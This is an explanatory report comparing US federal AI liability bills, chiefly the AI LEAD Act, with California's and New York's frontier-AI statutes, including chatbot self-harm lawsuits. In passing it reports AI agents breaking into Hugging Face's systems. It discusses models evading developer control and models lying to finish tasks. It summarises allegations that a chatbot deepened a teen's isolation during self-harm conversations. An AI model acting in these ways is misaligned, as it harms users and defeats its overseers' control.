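# Federal AI liability bills and state frontier AI statutes compared

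## Lawsuits and regulation as two ways to make AI developers careful

U.S. lawmakers have tried to make the companies that build powerful AI systems careful in two ways, liability and regulation. Under liability, a person injured by an AI system can sue the company for damages. Under regulation, a legislature sets requirements for developers and a public official enforces them. The main liability bill is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin (D-IL) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) introduced in 2025. California has enacted SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York has enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, both of which regulate the largest developers. Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026, when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states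 moving ahead without one.

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that both ideas had advocates at a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted AI developers to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. When a faulty product hurts someone, he said, "the people who made it have to pay for it". Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI laboratories to study their models, pressed for public disclosure of what the models can do, how well their safeguards work, and when agents have misbehaved.

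### How a damages suit works

A damages suit of this kind belongs to tort law, which covers wrongs for which one party owes another compensation. The person who sues, the claimant, must normally prove each part of the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The most common ground is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists what such a claim generally needs: the party sued owed the claimant care, took too little of it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognizes. A grocery store where an employee mops the floor, puts out no sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist supplies an everyday example:

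1. **Duty.** The store owes its customers reasonable care.
2. **Breach.** A careful store would have put out a sign, and this one did not.
3. **Proximate cause.** The wet floor must have led to the fall, and the fall must be the sort of result that a sensible person would foresee. If lightning strikes the customer on the way home from the hospital, the store does not pay for that, although she would have been elsewhere but for the fall.
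4. **Harm.** The customer has a broken wrist, a medical bill and lost wages.
5. **Award.** The court orders the store to pay damages, a sum meant to make up for the loss. For outrageous conduct some courts add punitive damages, whose purpose is to punish.

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from defective products. It changes the second step, because the claimant points to a defect in the product. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every unit has it. An example is a space heater that tips over easily and keeps running on its side. The claimant must usually show that the maker could have adopted a safer design, known as a reasonable alternative design, such as the same heater with a switch that cuts the power when it tilts. A failure to warn is a defect in what the maker tells the buyer. A drain cleaner that gives off poisonous gas when it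 meets bleach has this defect if its label omits the danger, even if the liquid is exactly what the maker intended.

Strict liability goes further and requires the maker to pay for harm from a defect even if it took all possible care. The standard example is a soda bottle that bursts in a customer's hand because of a crack that no inspection would have found. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the causal link and the harm. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* includes all of these theories. Liability under its design and warning provisions depends on reasonable care, while a separate provision imposes strict liability for a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition.

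It is uncertain whether existing product liability law covers AI. The speakers whom Keith reported thought that product liability claims could apply if an AI system qualifies as a product. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary of their bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would settle this by classifying AI systems as products, and would create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. A right to sue under a statute is called a private right of action. For example, a tenant can use one to sue her landlord under a state deposit law without waiting for a housing inspector to act. If a statute has no private right of action, an injured person may still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but she cannot sue simply because the company broke the statute.

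### How a regulatory statute works

A regulatory statute can apply long before anyone gets hurt. For example, a health code requires restaurants to keep meat below a certain temperature, and an inspector checks compliance by visiting and reading the restaurant's logs. If the refrigerator is too warm, the restaurant has violated the code, whether or not anyone has fallen ill.

A violator typically faces a civil penalty or an injunction. A civil penalty is money the violator pays to the government for breaking a statute, whether or not anyone receives compensation. For example, a driver who gets a parking ticket pays the city even though the parked car injured nobody. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to keep a restaurant's kitchen closed until the refrigerator is repaired. Neither a civil penalty nor an injunction compensates a diner who got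 sick.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act follow this pattern, but they rely on documents instead of inspections. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must report certain incidents to the state. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty in court. The law firm Goodwin lists three grounds for a penalty under SB 53: failing to publish or report what the law requires, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the developer's own framework.

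The methods also differ in who decides how much care is enough. In a negligence suit, a judge or jury decides after the accident, knowing its details. Under a health code, officials decide beforehand. SB 53 leaves a good part of that decision to the developer, which must address a list of subjects in its framework but chooses much of what it promises on each.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

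The state laws apply to a small class of AI models. Developers train a model by having computers process data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the very large set of numerical values on which its behavior depends. Under SB 53, according to Goodwin, a foundation model is one trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number, and ten thousand such chips would need nearly four months.

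A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. One with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. The final RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, as the law firm Wiley explained in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Computing power and revenue are imperfect proxies for danger, since a developer may find a way to build an equally capable model with less computing power. SB 53 therefore requires the California Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change the definitions. The AI LEAD Act has no size threshold. It would cover nearly any software that makes or helps make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and it would apply to developers and some deployers (the people and firms that use or operate an AI system).

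Catastrophic risk, in SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The size of the harm alone is not enough. The incident must also be of a kind that the statute lists:

- the model helps someone to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
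- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from events to which the model did not materially contribute. New York's final definition is close to California's. Two earlier texts, California's SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, used the term "critical harm" for the same idea and set different thresholds. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which each statute defines by its own list. Both lists include a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury.

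Harm on this scale differs greatly from the cases that prompted the AI LEAD Act, whose findings cite teenagers who died after an AI chatbot exploited them. One difference is that it is rare. Heater manufacturers, their insurers and the courts learn from a steady run of small fires, but developers of frontier models and their regulators have no comparable series of smaller catastrophes to learn from. Regulators must write rules for events that may never have happened.

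The harm is also very large. The $1 billion threshold for property damage is twice the annual revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer. A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. Victims do not receive the unpaid part, and the prospect of owing it gives the company little extra reason to be careful.

Often a criminal would use the developer's model to harm the victims. If someone uses a model's advice to make a pathogen, for example, the developer's lawyers will argue that the attacker, not the model's design, was the proximate cause of the deaths. The panelists in Keith's report saw difficulty both when a user deliberately directs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks through other software on its own) to do wrong and when several parties have modified an open-source model (one that anyone may download and change).

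A dangerous model may also never reach a customer. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and code. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to a research model that it used only internally. Product liability law developed around goods that leave the factory, and the AI LEAD Act tests for a defect at the time of "sale or distribution". Both state laws, by contrast, cover catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models.

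### The measures in December 2026

Six measures matter most for the comparison. Two came after the breach at Hugging Face or in the days around its disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Republican of California, and Lori Trahan, Democrat of Massachusetts, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. It borrows heavily from the state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, Democrat of Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its scope but mentions no maximum sum.

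| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who must act | Who enforces | Maximum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Developers of the most advanced models | State attorney general | Civil penalty set as a share of the cost of the computing used in training |
| AI LEAD Act (Congress, 2025) | Bill, not enacted | Developers of AI systems; deployers in some cases | Injured people, singly or as a class; U.S. and state attorneys general | Damages with no stated cap; civil penalties in suits by the U.S. attorney general |
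| SB 53 (California, 2025) | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers, above all large ones | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025; final version March 2026) | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers, above all large ones | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress, July 2026) | Bill in House committee, under revision | Frontier developers, in three tiers | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
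| AI Agent Accountability Act (Congress, October 2026) | Proposal, not enacted | Developers and operators of AI agents | U.S. and state attorneys general | Criminal and civil liability; no figure reported |

The sums in the last column measure different things. Damages rise with the harm, so an uncapped award for a catastrophe could run to billions of dollars. A civil penalty depends on the number of violations, and under the FRONTIER Act also on the number of days, so it may be the same whether or not a disaster followed. The FRONTIER Act also defines "large frontier developer" differently from the state laws. Under the Act, the developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, while the state laws set only a revenue threshold, of more than $500 million a year. Any federal bill that Congress has not passed when its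 current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Several of these measures combine lawsuits and regulation. SB 1047, a state regulatory bill, called for safety testing, audits and what Goodwin calls "kill switches", but it also contained a duty of care, the central idea of negligence law, which the attorney general would have enforced. SB 53 lets employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, but it gives injured members of the public no right to sue. The federal AI LEAD Act would let the U.S. attorney general seek civil penalties and injunctions. It would also treat a product that violates an applicable safety statute as defective with respect to the risks that statute addresses, so a regulatory violation could help a claimant win damages.

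Other federal bills have little to do with compensation. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and outside audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require leading AI companies to report incidents and build ways to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

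Two questions therefore distinguish the measures better than the words "liability" and "regulation": what each makes a developer do before any harm occurs, and what follows for the developer and the victims afterwards. Durbin and Hawley stress that their bill prescribes no particular steps in development, so a developer's precautions would depend on how seriously it took the prospect of paying for harm later. SB 53 requires a good deal of developers beforehand, but if a catastrophe occurred, its penalties would go to the state, and victims would have to seek compensation under other law.

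## The AI LEAD Act and its federal right to sue over defective AI

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) takes up the liability half of a framework for AI legislation that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, published two years earlier, in September 2023. The framework proposed a private right of action for people harmed by AI systems and an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most suits over what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

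On September 29, 2025, Hawley introduced the two halves as separate bills. His bill with Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, deals with liability. His bill with Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would have the federal government test advanced models. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same day, and Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026.

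By 2025 the argument for liability was mostly about children. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents described how AI chatbots had harmed their children. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app, testified to the committee that month. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to product features including a memory that captures a "psychiatric profile" of young users. Her lawsuit made a similar complaint and led to the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

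### Courts on whether a chatbot is a product

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss her main claims. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the passage in which the judge treated the app as a product for claims about flaws in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas it conveyed. A product claim could therefore go ahead over the app's failure to check users' ages, but not over a harmful idea that a character expressed.

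Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open after the ruling. The second reading is safer because, on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the case never reached trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle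 lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

The other leading case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that on February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F* (2026) summarizes the petition, which described eight of the cases, including five that concerned deaths, two of them of minors.

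OpenAI's filings in that proceeding call ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agrees, the product liability claims will probably fail, because product liability law covers products, not services. The families' negligence claims do not depend on the label in the same way. OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, where survivors and victims' families sued over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that in October 2026 the company told a federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. The claimants amended their complaints, and by November 25 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. In a suit over another suicide, Google similarly argues that a chatbot's changing outputs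 are not suitable targets for a product claim, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

Some rulings have favored claimants without settling the issue. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, pursue OpenAI while his mother's estate sued separately in state court. The ruling, described in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, decided only whether the two suits could proceed at the same time. A California order in a social media case may matter more. On June 9, 2026, the judge upheld a jury verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a minor, because the evidence pointed to the platforms' design, regardless of their content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases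 Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) predicts that claimants against AI companies will rely on the same distinction, though Meta has said it expects an appeal court to overturn the ruling.

State officials have found a way to sue without settling whether AI is a product or a service. Consumer protection law generally forbids deceiving customers about either. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, and Florida had already sued in June. The main charge in the new suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

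The AI LEAD Act would end the dispute for claims under federal law, since it defines every AI system as a "covered product". Defendants could still raise some defenses. The bill does not mention Section 230. One of its findings says it regulates products "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress cannot decide by a finding what the First Amendment protects. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but a later court could hold that such output is protected.

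### Four grounds for suing a developer

Section 101 gives a claimant four grounds. She needs to establish only one, by a preponderance of the evidence.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove, besides proximate cause and harm | Is reasonable care an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | The developer took too little care over the design and, usually, could have adopted a reasonable alternative | Yes |
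| Inadequate instructions or warnings | The developer took too little care to warn of a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen | Yes |
| Broken express warranty | The developer made a material statement or promise about the product, and the product did not match it | No |
| Defective condition | The product was unreasonably dangerous at the time of sale or distribution, in foreseeable use or misuse | No |

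Much of the bill's wording comes from two summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. The strict liability ground follows the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* of 1965, and the design rules follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* of 1998. Judges could therefore draw on decades of decisions about cars and power tools, although the bill's definitions are newer.

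The bill defines "harm" more broadly than ordinary product liability law does. Its definition includes death, injury, damage to other property, financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Courts normally don't award product liability damages for purely financial losses. Under the bill, a man whose AI bookkeeping program misfiled his taxes could sue the developer for the resulting fines.

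The bill also defines "design" broadly, to include choosing training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A developer that skips a safety test could therefore fail to take reasonable care over the design, even if no one can identify a faulty line of code. The definition also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Without those words, a developer could argue that it had not designed an ability that emerged unexpectedly from training.

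The words appear in a clause about the "usual result" of the development process, so a developer might still argue that a behavior seen once in a million conversations is not usual. The claimant must also normally show that the risk was foreseeable. A type of behavior can be foreseeable even if the details surprise the developer. For example, a developer may not predict which lie a model will tell, but may know from tests that the model sometimes lies to finish a task.

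In a design claim, the claimant must usually also prove a reasonable alternative design and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Proving this is harder for an AI model than for a space heater, because retraining the model may change many behaviors at once. Claimants will have a stronger case if they propose an alternative that the developer or a competitor already uses, such as a filter that ends certain conversations.

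The bill waives this requirement if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", a term it does not define. The Restatement's example is an exploding cigar, which is so dangerous and has so little use that a court could find it defective without evidence of a safer design. An AI tool whose only purpose was to steal from people's bank accounts might qualify. A general-purpose model probably would not, since its developer could point to its many useful applications.

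The bill also allows a court to infer a defect from circumstances, without proof of a specific flaw. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and must not have come solely from other causes. For comparison, if a new phone catches fire on a nightstand, its owner need not identify the faulty part, because phones do not ordinarily catch fire unless something is wrong with them. The provision could help claimants a good deal, since even the developer may be unable to trace a model's behavior to particular weights. It helps less with a new kind of accident, because nobody yet knows what ordinarily causes one. A developer could also argue that a claimant relying on inference must still prove an alternative design, because the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs applies "notwithstanding" that requirement, while the inference provision lacks that word.

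A developer need not warn of a risk that is open and obvious to an ordinary user. For users under 18, the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious.

A claimant can use the strict liability ground without having bought anything from the developer. The bill sets no test for whether a product is defective and unreasonably dangerous. In *Raine*, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family argues under existing law that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. If courts used that test under the bill, a claimant could perhaps win a case over a dangerous design without proving that an alternative design existed. Developers would object that this makes the alternative-design rule pointless, and the text partly supports them. The rule applies to actions alleging that a product is "unreasonably dangerous because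 of a defective design", which repeats a phrase from the strict liability ground. But the same sentence refers only to the negligent design ground. How strict the bill is would depend on whether courts applied the rule to strict liability claims too.

### Deployers, waivers, time limits and state law

Most businesses that use AI did not build it. Section 102 protects a deployer from liability for merely owning, licensing or using the system. For example, if a school licenses a tutoring chatbot and uses it as the developer intended, the family of a pupil harmed by the chatbot must sue the developer. The school becomes liable as if it were a developer only if it substantially modifies the chatbot, or if it causes the harm by intentionally using the chatbot contrary to its intended use.

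A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it and it changes what the product is for or how it works. This could leave developers of open models more exposed to liability than they might expect, because a developer that releases a model knowing people will remove its safeguards can hardly claim that it did not anticipate the change.

Section 302 makes the deployer liable as if it were the developer when the developer is insolvent, is outside the court's jurisdiction or for some other reason cannot be made to answer the claim. The school could then owe whatever the developer would have owed, though it did nothing wrong. It could seek repayment from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is insolvent. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that has no liability of its own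 and asks to be dismissed.

If the developer and the school both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The phrase combines two different rules. Under joint and several liability, a victim can normally collect the whole sum from either party. If a jury put 70 percent of a $1 million loss on the developer and 30 percent on the school, the family could collect the full $1 million from the school. Under the other rule, each party pays only for its own portion, so the school would owe $300,000.

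Section 201 forbids developers to use contracts or terms of service to waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm under the Act or state law. This ban appears to cover clauses that send users to private arbitration or bar class actions, both of which are common in consumer software.

A claimant would have four years to sue after she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The four years would not run while the claimant is a minor, so a child who discovers an injury at 14 could sue until age 22. Foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers before offering a product in the country, which would remove one practical obstacle to suing them.

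Section 501 applies the bill to any lawsuit filed on or after the date of enactment, even if the conduct and the harm came earlier. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to apply a statute to past conduct without a clear instruction from Congress, and section 501 is about as clear as such an instruction can be. Developers could not have adjusted their past conduct to a law that did not yet exist, so this provision does more to compensate victims than to prevent harm.

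Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal statute can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which lets stronger state rules survive. Section 304 sets a floor. It displaces state law only where that law conflicts with the AI LEAD Act, and it expressly permits states to adopt stronger protections. It would probably displace a state law giving AI companies immunity from product claims but leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force.

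### A chatbot self-harm suit under the bill

*Raine* is the kind of case the bill was written to address. The bill would not apply to that suit, because section 501 covers only new actions and the family has already sued under California law. It could apply if the parents of another teenager brought the same claims after enactment.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the Raines could sue in federal court as Adam's legal representatives. OpenAI could not avoid liability by calling ChatGPT a service, because it is an AI system. To prove negligent design, the Raines would need evidence that OpenAI was careless and that a safer design was available. They allege both. The *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, describes the claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and kept the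 conversation going while the self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. This allegation strongly supports the existence of a safer design, because it involves technology OpenAI had already built.

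OpenAI could answer that cutting off a distressed person may itself be dangerous and that offering help is safer. A jury would have to decide after hearing experts from each side.

The parents could add that OpenAI gave no adequate warning of what long conversations might do to a vulnerable teenager. The bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to minors, so OpenAI would have to rebut that presumption before arguing that the danger was obvious. To establish strict liability, the parents would argue that the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous when OpenAI released it. If OpenAI replied that the boy had broken its terms of use, they would need to show that such misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Inferring a defect from the circumstances would help them least, since suicide has many causes and does not ordinarily result from a faulty product.

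Causation would remain the hardest issue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defense that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The bill leaves "proximate cause" undefined, so this defense would be as strong under federal law as it is in California. If the parents won, they could recover damages and legal fees. They could also seek an injunction requiring OpenAI to change the product, but federal courts usually require people seeking injunctions to show that they face future harm themselves, so an attorney general would be better placed to seek one.

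The bill would settle whether an AI system is a product but leave the medical and factual questions open. In this type of case, a consumer used a released product and a person has already been harmed.

### How far the bill reaches frontier risk

A catastrophe involving a frontier model may lack all of those features. The bill has no size threshold, so it applies to frontier models, but three parts of its text fit them poorly.

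**Internal models.** Strict liability requires that the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". The alternative-design rule contains the same phrase, and the provision on warnings refers to the time when the product left the developer's control. If a research model running on the developer's own computers causes damage, as in the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, the developer will argue that it never sold or distributed the model.

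A claimant could reasonably reply that the bill covers products that stay in-house. It defines a developer to include someone who designs an AI system for "the person's own personal or commercial use", and defines harm by reference to the "use" of a product. Those definitions would have little purpose if the bill never reached in-house products. The basic ground of negligent design also does not mention a sale. Only the alternative-design rule does, and a court could read that rule as fixing a date for products the developer sells, without exempting the rest. This argument is plausible for negligent design but much weaker for strict liability, where the time of sale or distribution is part of the ground itself.

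Section 301 allows suits by the U.S. attorney general, any state attorney general, an individual or an individual's legal representative, and a class of individuals. It does not list companies, though a model that breaks into a company's servers may injure no individual directly. The omission is odd because the headings of sections 101 and 102 refer to "harm to business or consumer" and the findings mention small businesses. The bill also defines "claimant" as any "person" who brings an action, and "person" as including corporations.

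The bill is still better read as not letting companies sue, though a company could cite those passages to argue that Congress meant to let it. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another federal statute meant a human being, and noted that Congress ordinarily uses "person" when it wants to include organizations. The AI LEAD Act defines "person" broadly but uses "individual" in its list of who may sue. The sponsors' summary repeats that list without adding companies. An attorney general could bring a case after an attack on a company, but the bill provides for damages "on behalf of individuals", so the company might receive nothing. It would have to rely on state law, which the bill largely preserves.

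A court order is most useful against a catastrophe if it comes in time to prevent it. Section 301 allows an injunction for "a violation of section 101, 102, or 201". Section 101 makes a developer liable if a lack of care or a defect was the proximate cause of harm to the claimant, but it does not expressly forbid any conduct. On that wording, even a reckless developer seems not to violate section 101 until someone has suffered harm. Only the ban on waivers in section 201 is plainly enforceable before an injury.

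A government lawyer seeking an injunction before any harm occurs could argue that the violation is the failure to take reasonable care, and that harm matters only for damages. Courts have long issued injunctions against threatened wrongs, and an order available only after the harm would be of little use. But the bill's text gives this argument limited support, because a claimant must establish harm under each ground for liability. Waiting for a minor accident would be more promising. If a model had already caused a small financial loss, an attorney general could allege a completed violation and ask for an order that also addressed the larger danger. It is uncertain whether judges would restrict the whole model on that basis.

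The U.S. attorney general could also seek civil penalties, but the bill does not set an amount or a method for calculating one.

### Arguments for and against the bill

When introducing the bill, Hawley said that a parent can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures a child, so "why should AI be treated any differently?" Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project argued that liability makes companies consider safety throughout development, not only after a product fails. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI compared the bill with the history of social media, where he blames Section 230 for shielding companies from accountability.

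Some endorsers have an interest in litigation. The American Association for Justice represents trial lawyers, and Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced the *Raine* suit as co-counsel for the family. That does not make their arguments wrong, and an AI company, Bria AI, also supported the bill. Its strategy officer praised the bill for "creating clear, transparent standards for responsible development", but beyond a duty of reasonable care, the text contains almost no standards that a developer could follow. Jurors would set them case by case, which makes the bill flexible but makes it harder for a company to know in advance what it must do.

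*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would make developers and deployers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools and would weaken American leadership in AI. The article does not estimate how large these burdens would be, and precautions are worthwhile when they prevent a larger loss. Its concern about the definition of harm is better founded. Persuasion, advertising and fiction all change how people behave, so a right to sue over an offensive "distortion" of behavior could reach far beyond dangerous products. It could also conflict with the First Amendment, whose application to chatbots Reason describes as legally ambiguous. Hawley's comparison with toy cars does not address this problem, because toy cars do not produce speech.

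The bill could also change behavior less than its sponsors hope. The families in *Garcia* and *Raine* sued without it, on theories much like those in section 101. The bill would mainly give such plaintiffs more certainty at the outset of a suit, a uniform federal claim and a ban on waivers. Hawley has since proposed a plan for AI agents, which MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes as targeting reckless design. Recklessness is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care.

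### Senator Blackburn's draft and the evaluation bill

On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. Like the 2023 framework, it combines liability and federal oversight in one bill. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes liability provisions that closely match those of the AI LEAD Act: negligence, warranty and strict liability claims, the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, the same treatment of deployers that modify or misuse a product, and a ban on unreasonable waivers. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years, removing a defense that the AI LEAD Act leaves in place.

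The draft adds a mandatory evaluation program for advanced AI under the Secretary of Energy. The program would include blind evaluations, protocols for containing dangerous systems, and red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A developer that failed to participate could face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program does not depend on an injury, a claimant or proof of causation, so it could restrain a developer where section 101 is weakest.

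The evaluation program resembles the one in S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025. According to Reason, that bill would require developers of advanced systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing and approval before deployment, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department would collect data on the likelihood of loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure. It would also assess whether AI could reach superintelligence and recommend responses, "including potential nationalization". A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of $1 million a day.

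Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The strength of his objection depends on what developers would have to do to comply. If they only had to take part in the tests and share information, the government would learn about dangerous models but could not easily stop one. If the department could withhold approval, it would have the veto Ball fears, but it would also have a power to prevent catastrophe that a damages suit lacks.

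Blackburn had not formally introduced her draft when Barnes & Thornburg described it on March 20. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), Manatt judged the draft unlikely to advance in its current form, presumably in part because it also covers copyright, children's online safety, political bias and the electricity costs of data centers. Manatt expected its liability and evaluation provisions to reappear in narrower bills.

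## California's SB 1047 and its duty of care enforced by the attorney general

A year before Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, California's legislature tried to combine a negligence standard with public enforcement. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, and both houses passed the final version in late August 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but only the attorney general could have sued those that failed to. AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

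### Covered models and critical harm

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices. Unlike the later state laws, the bill had no revenue test. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as many operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill was aimed mainly at models that did not yet exist.

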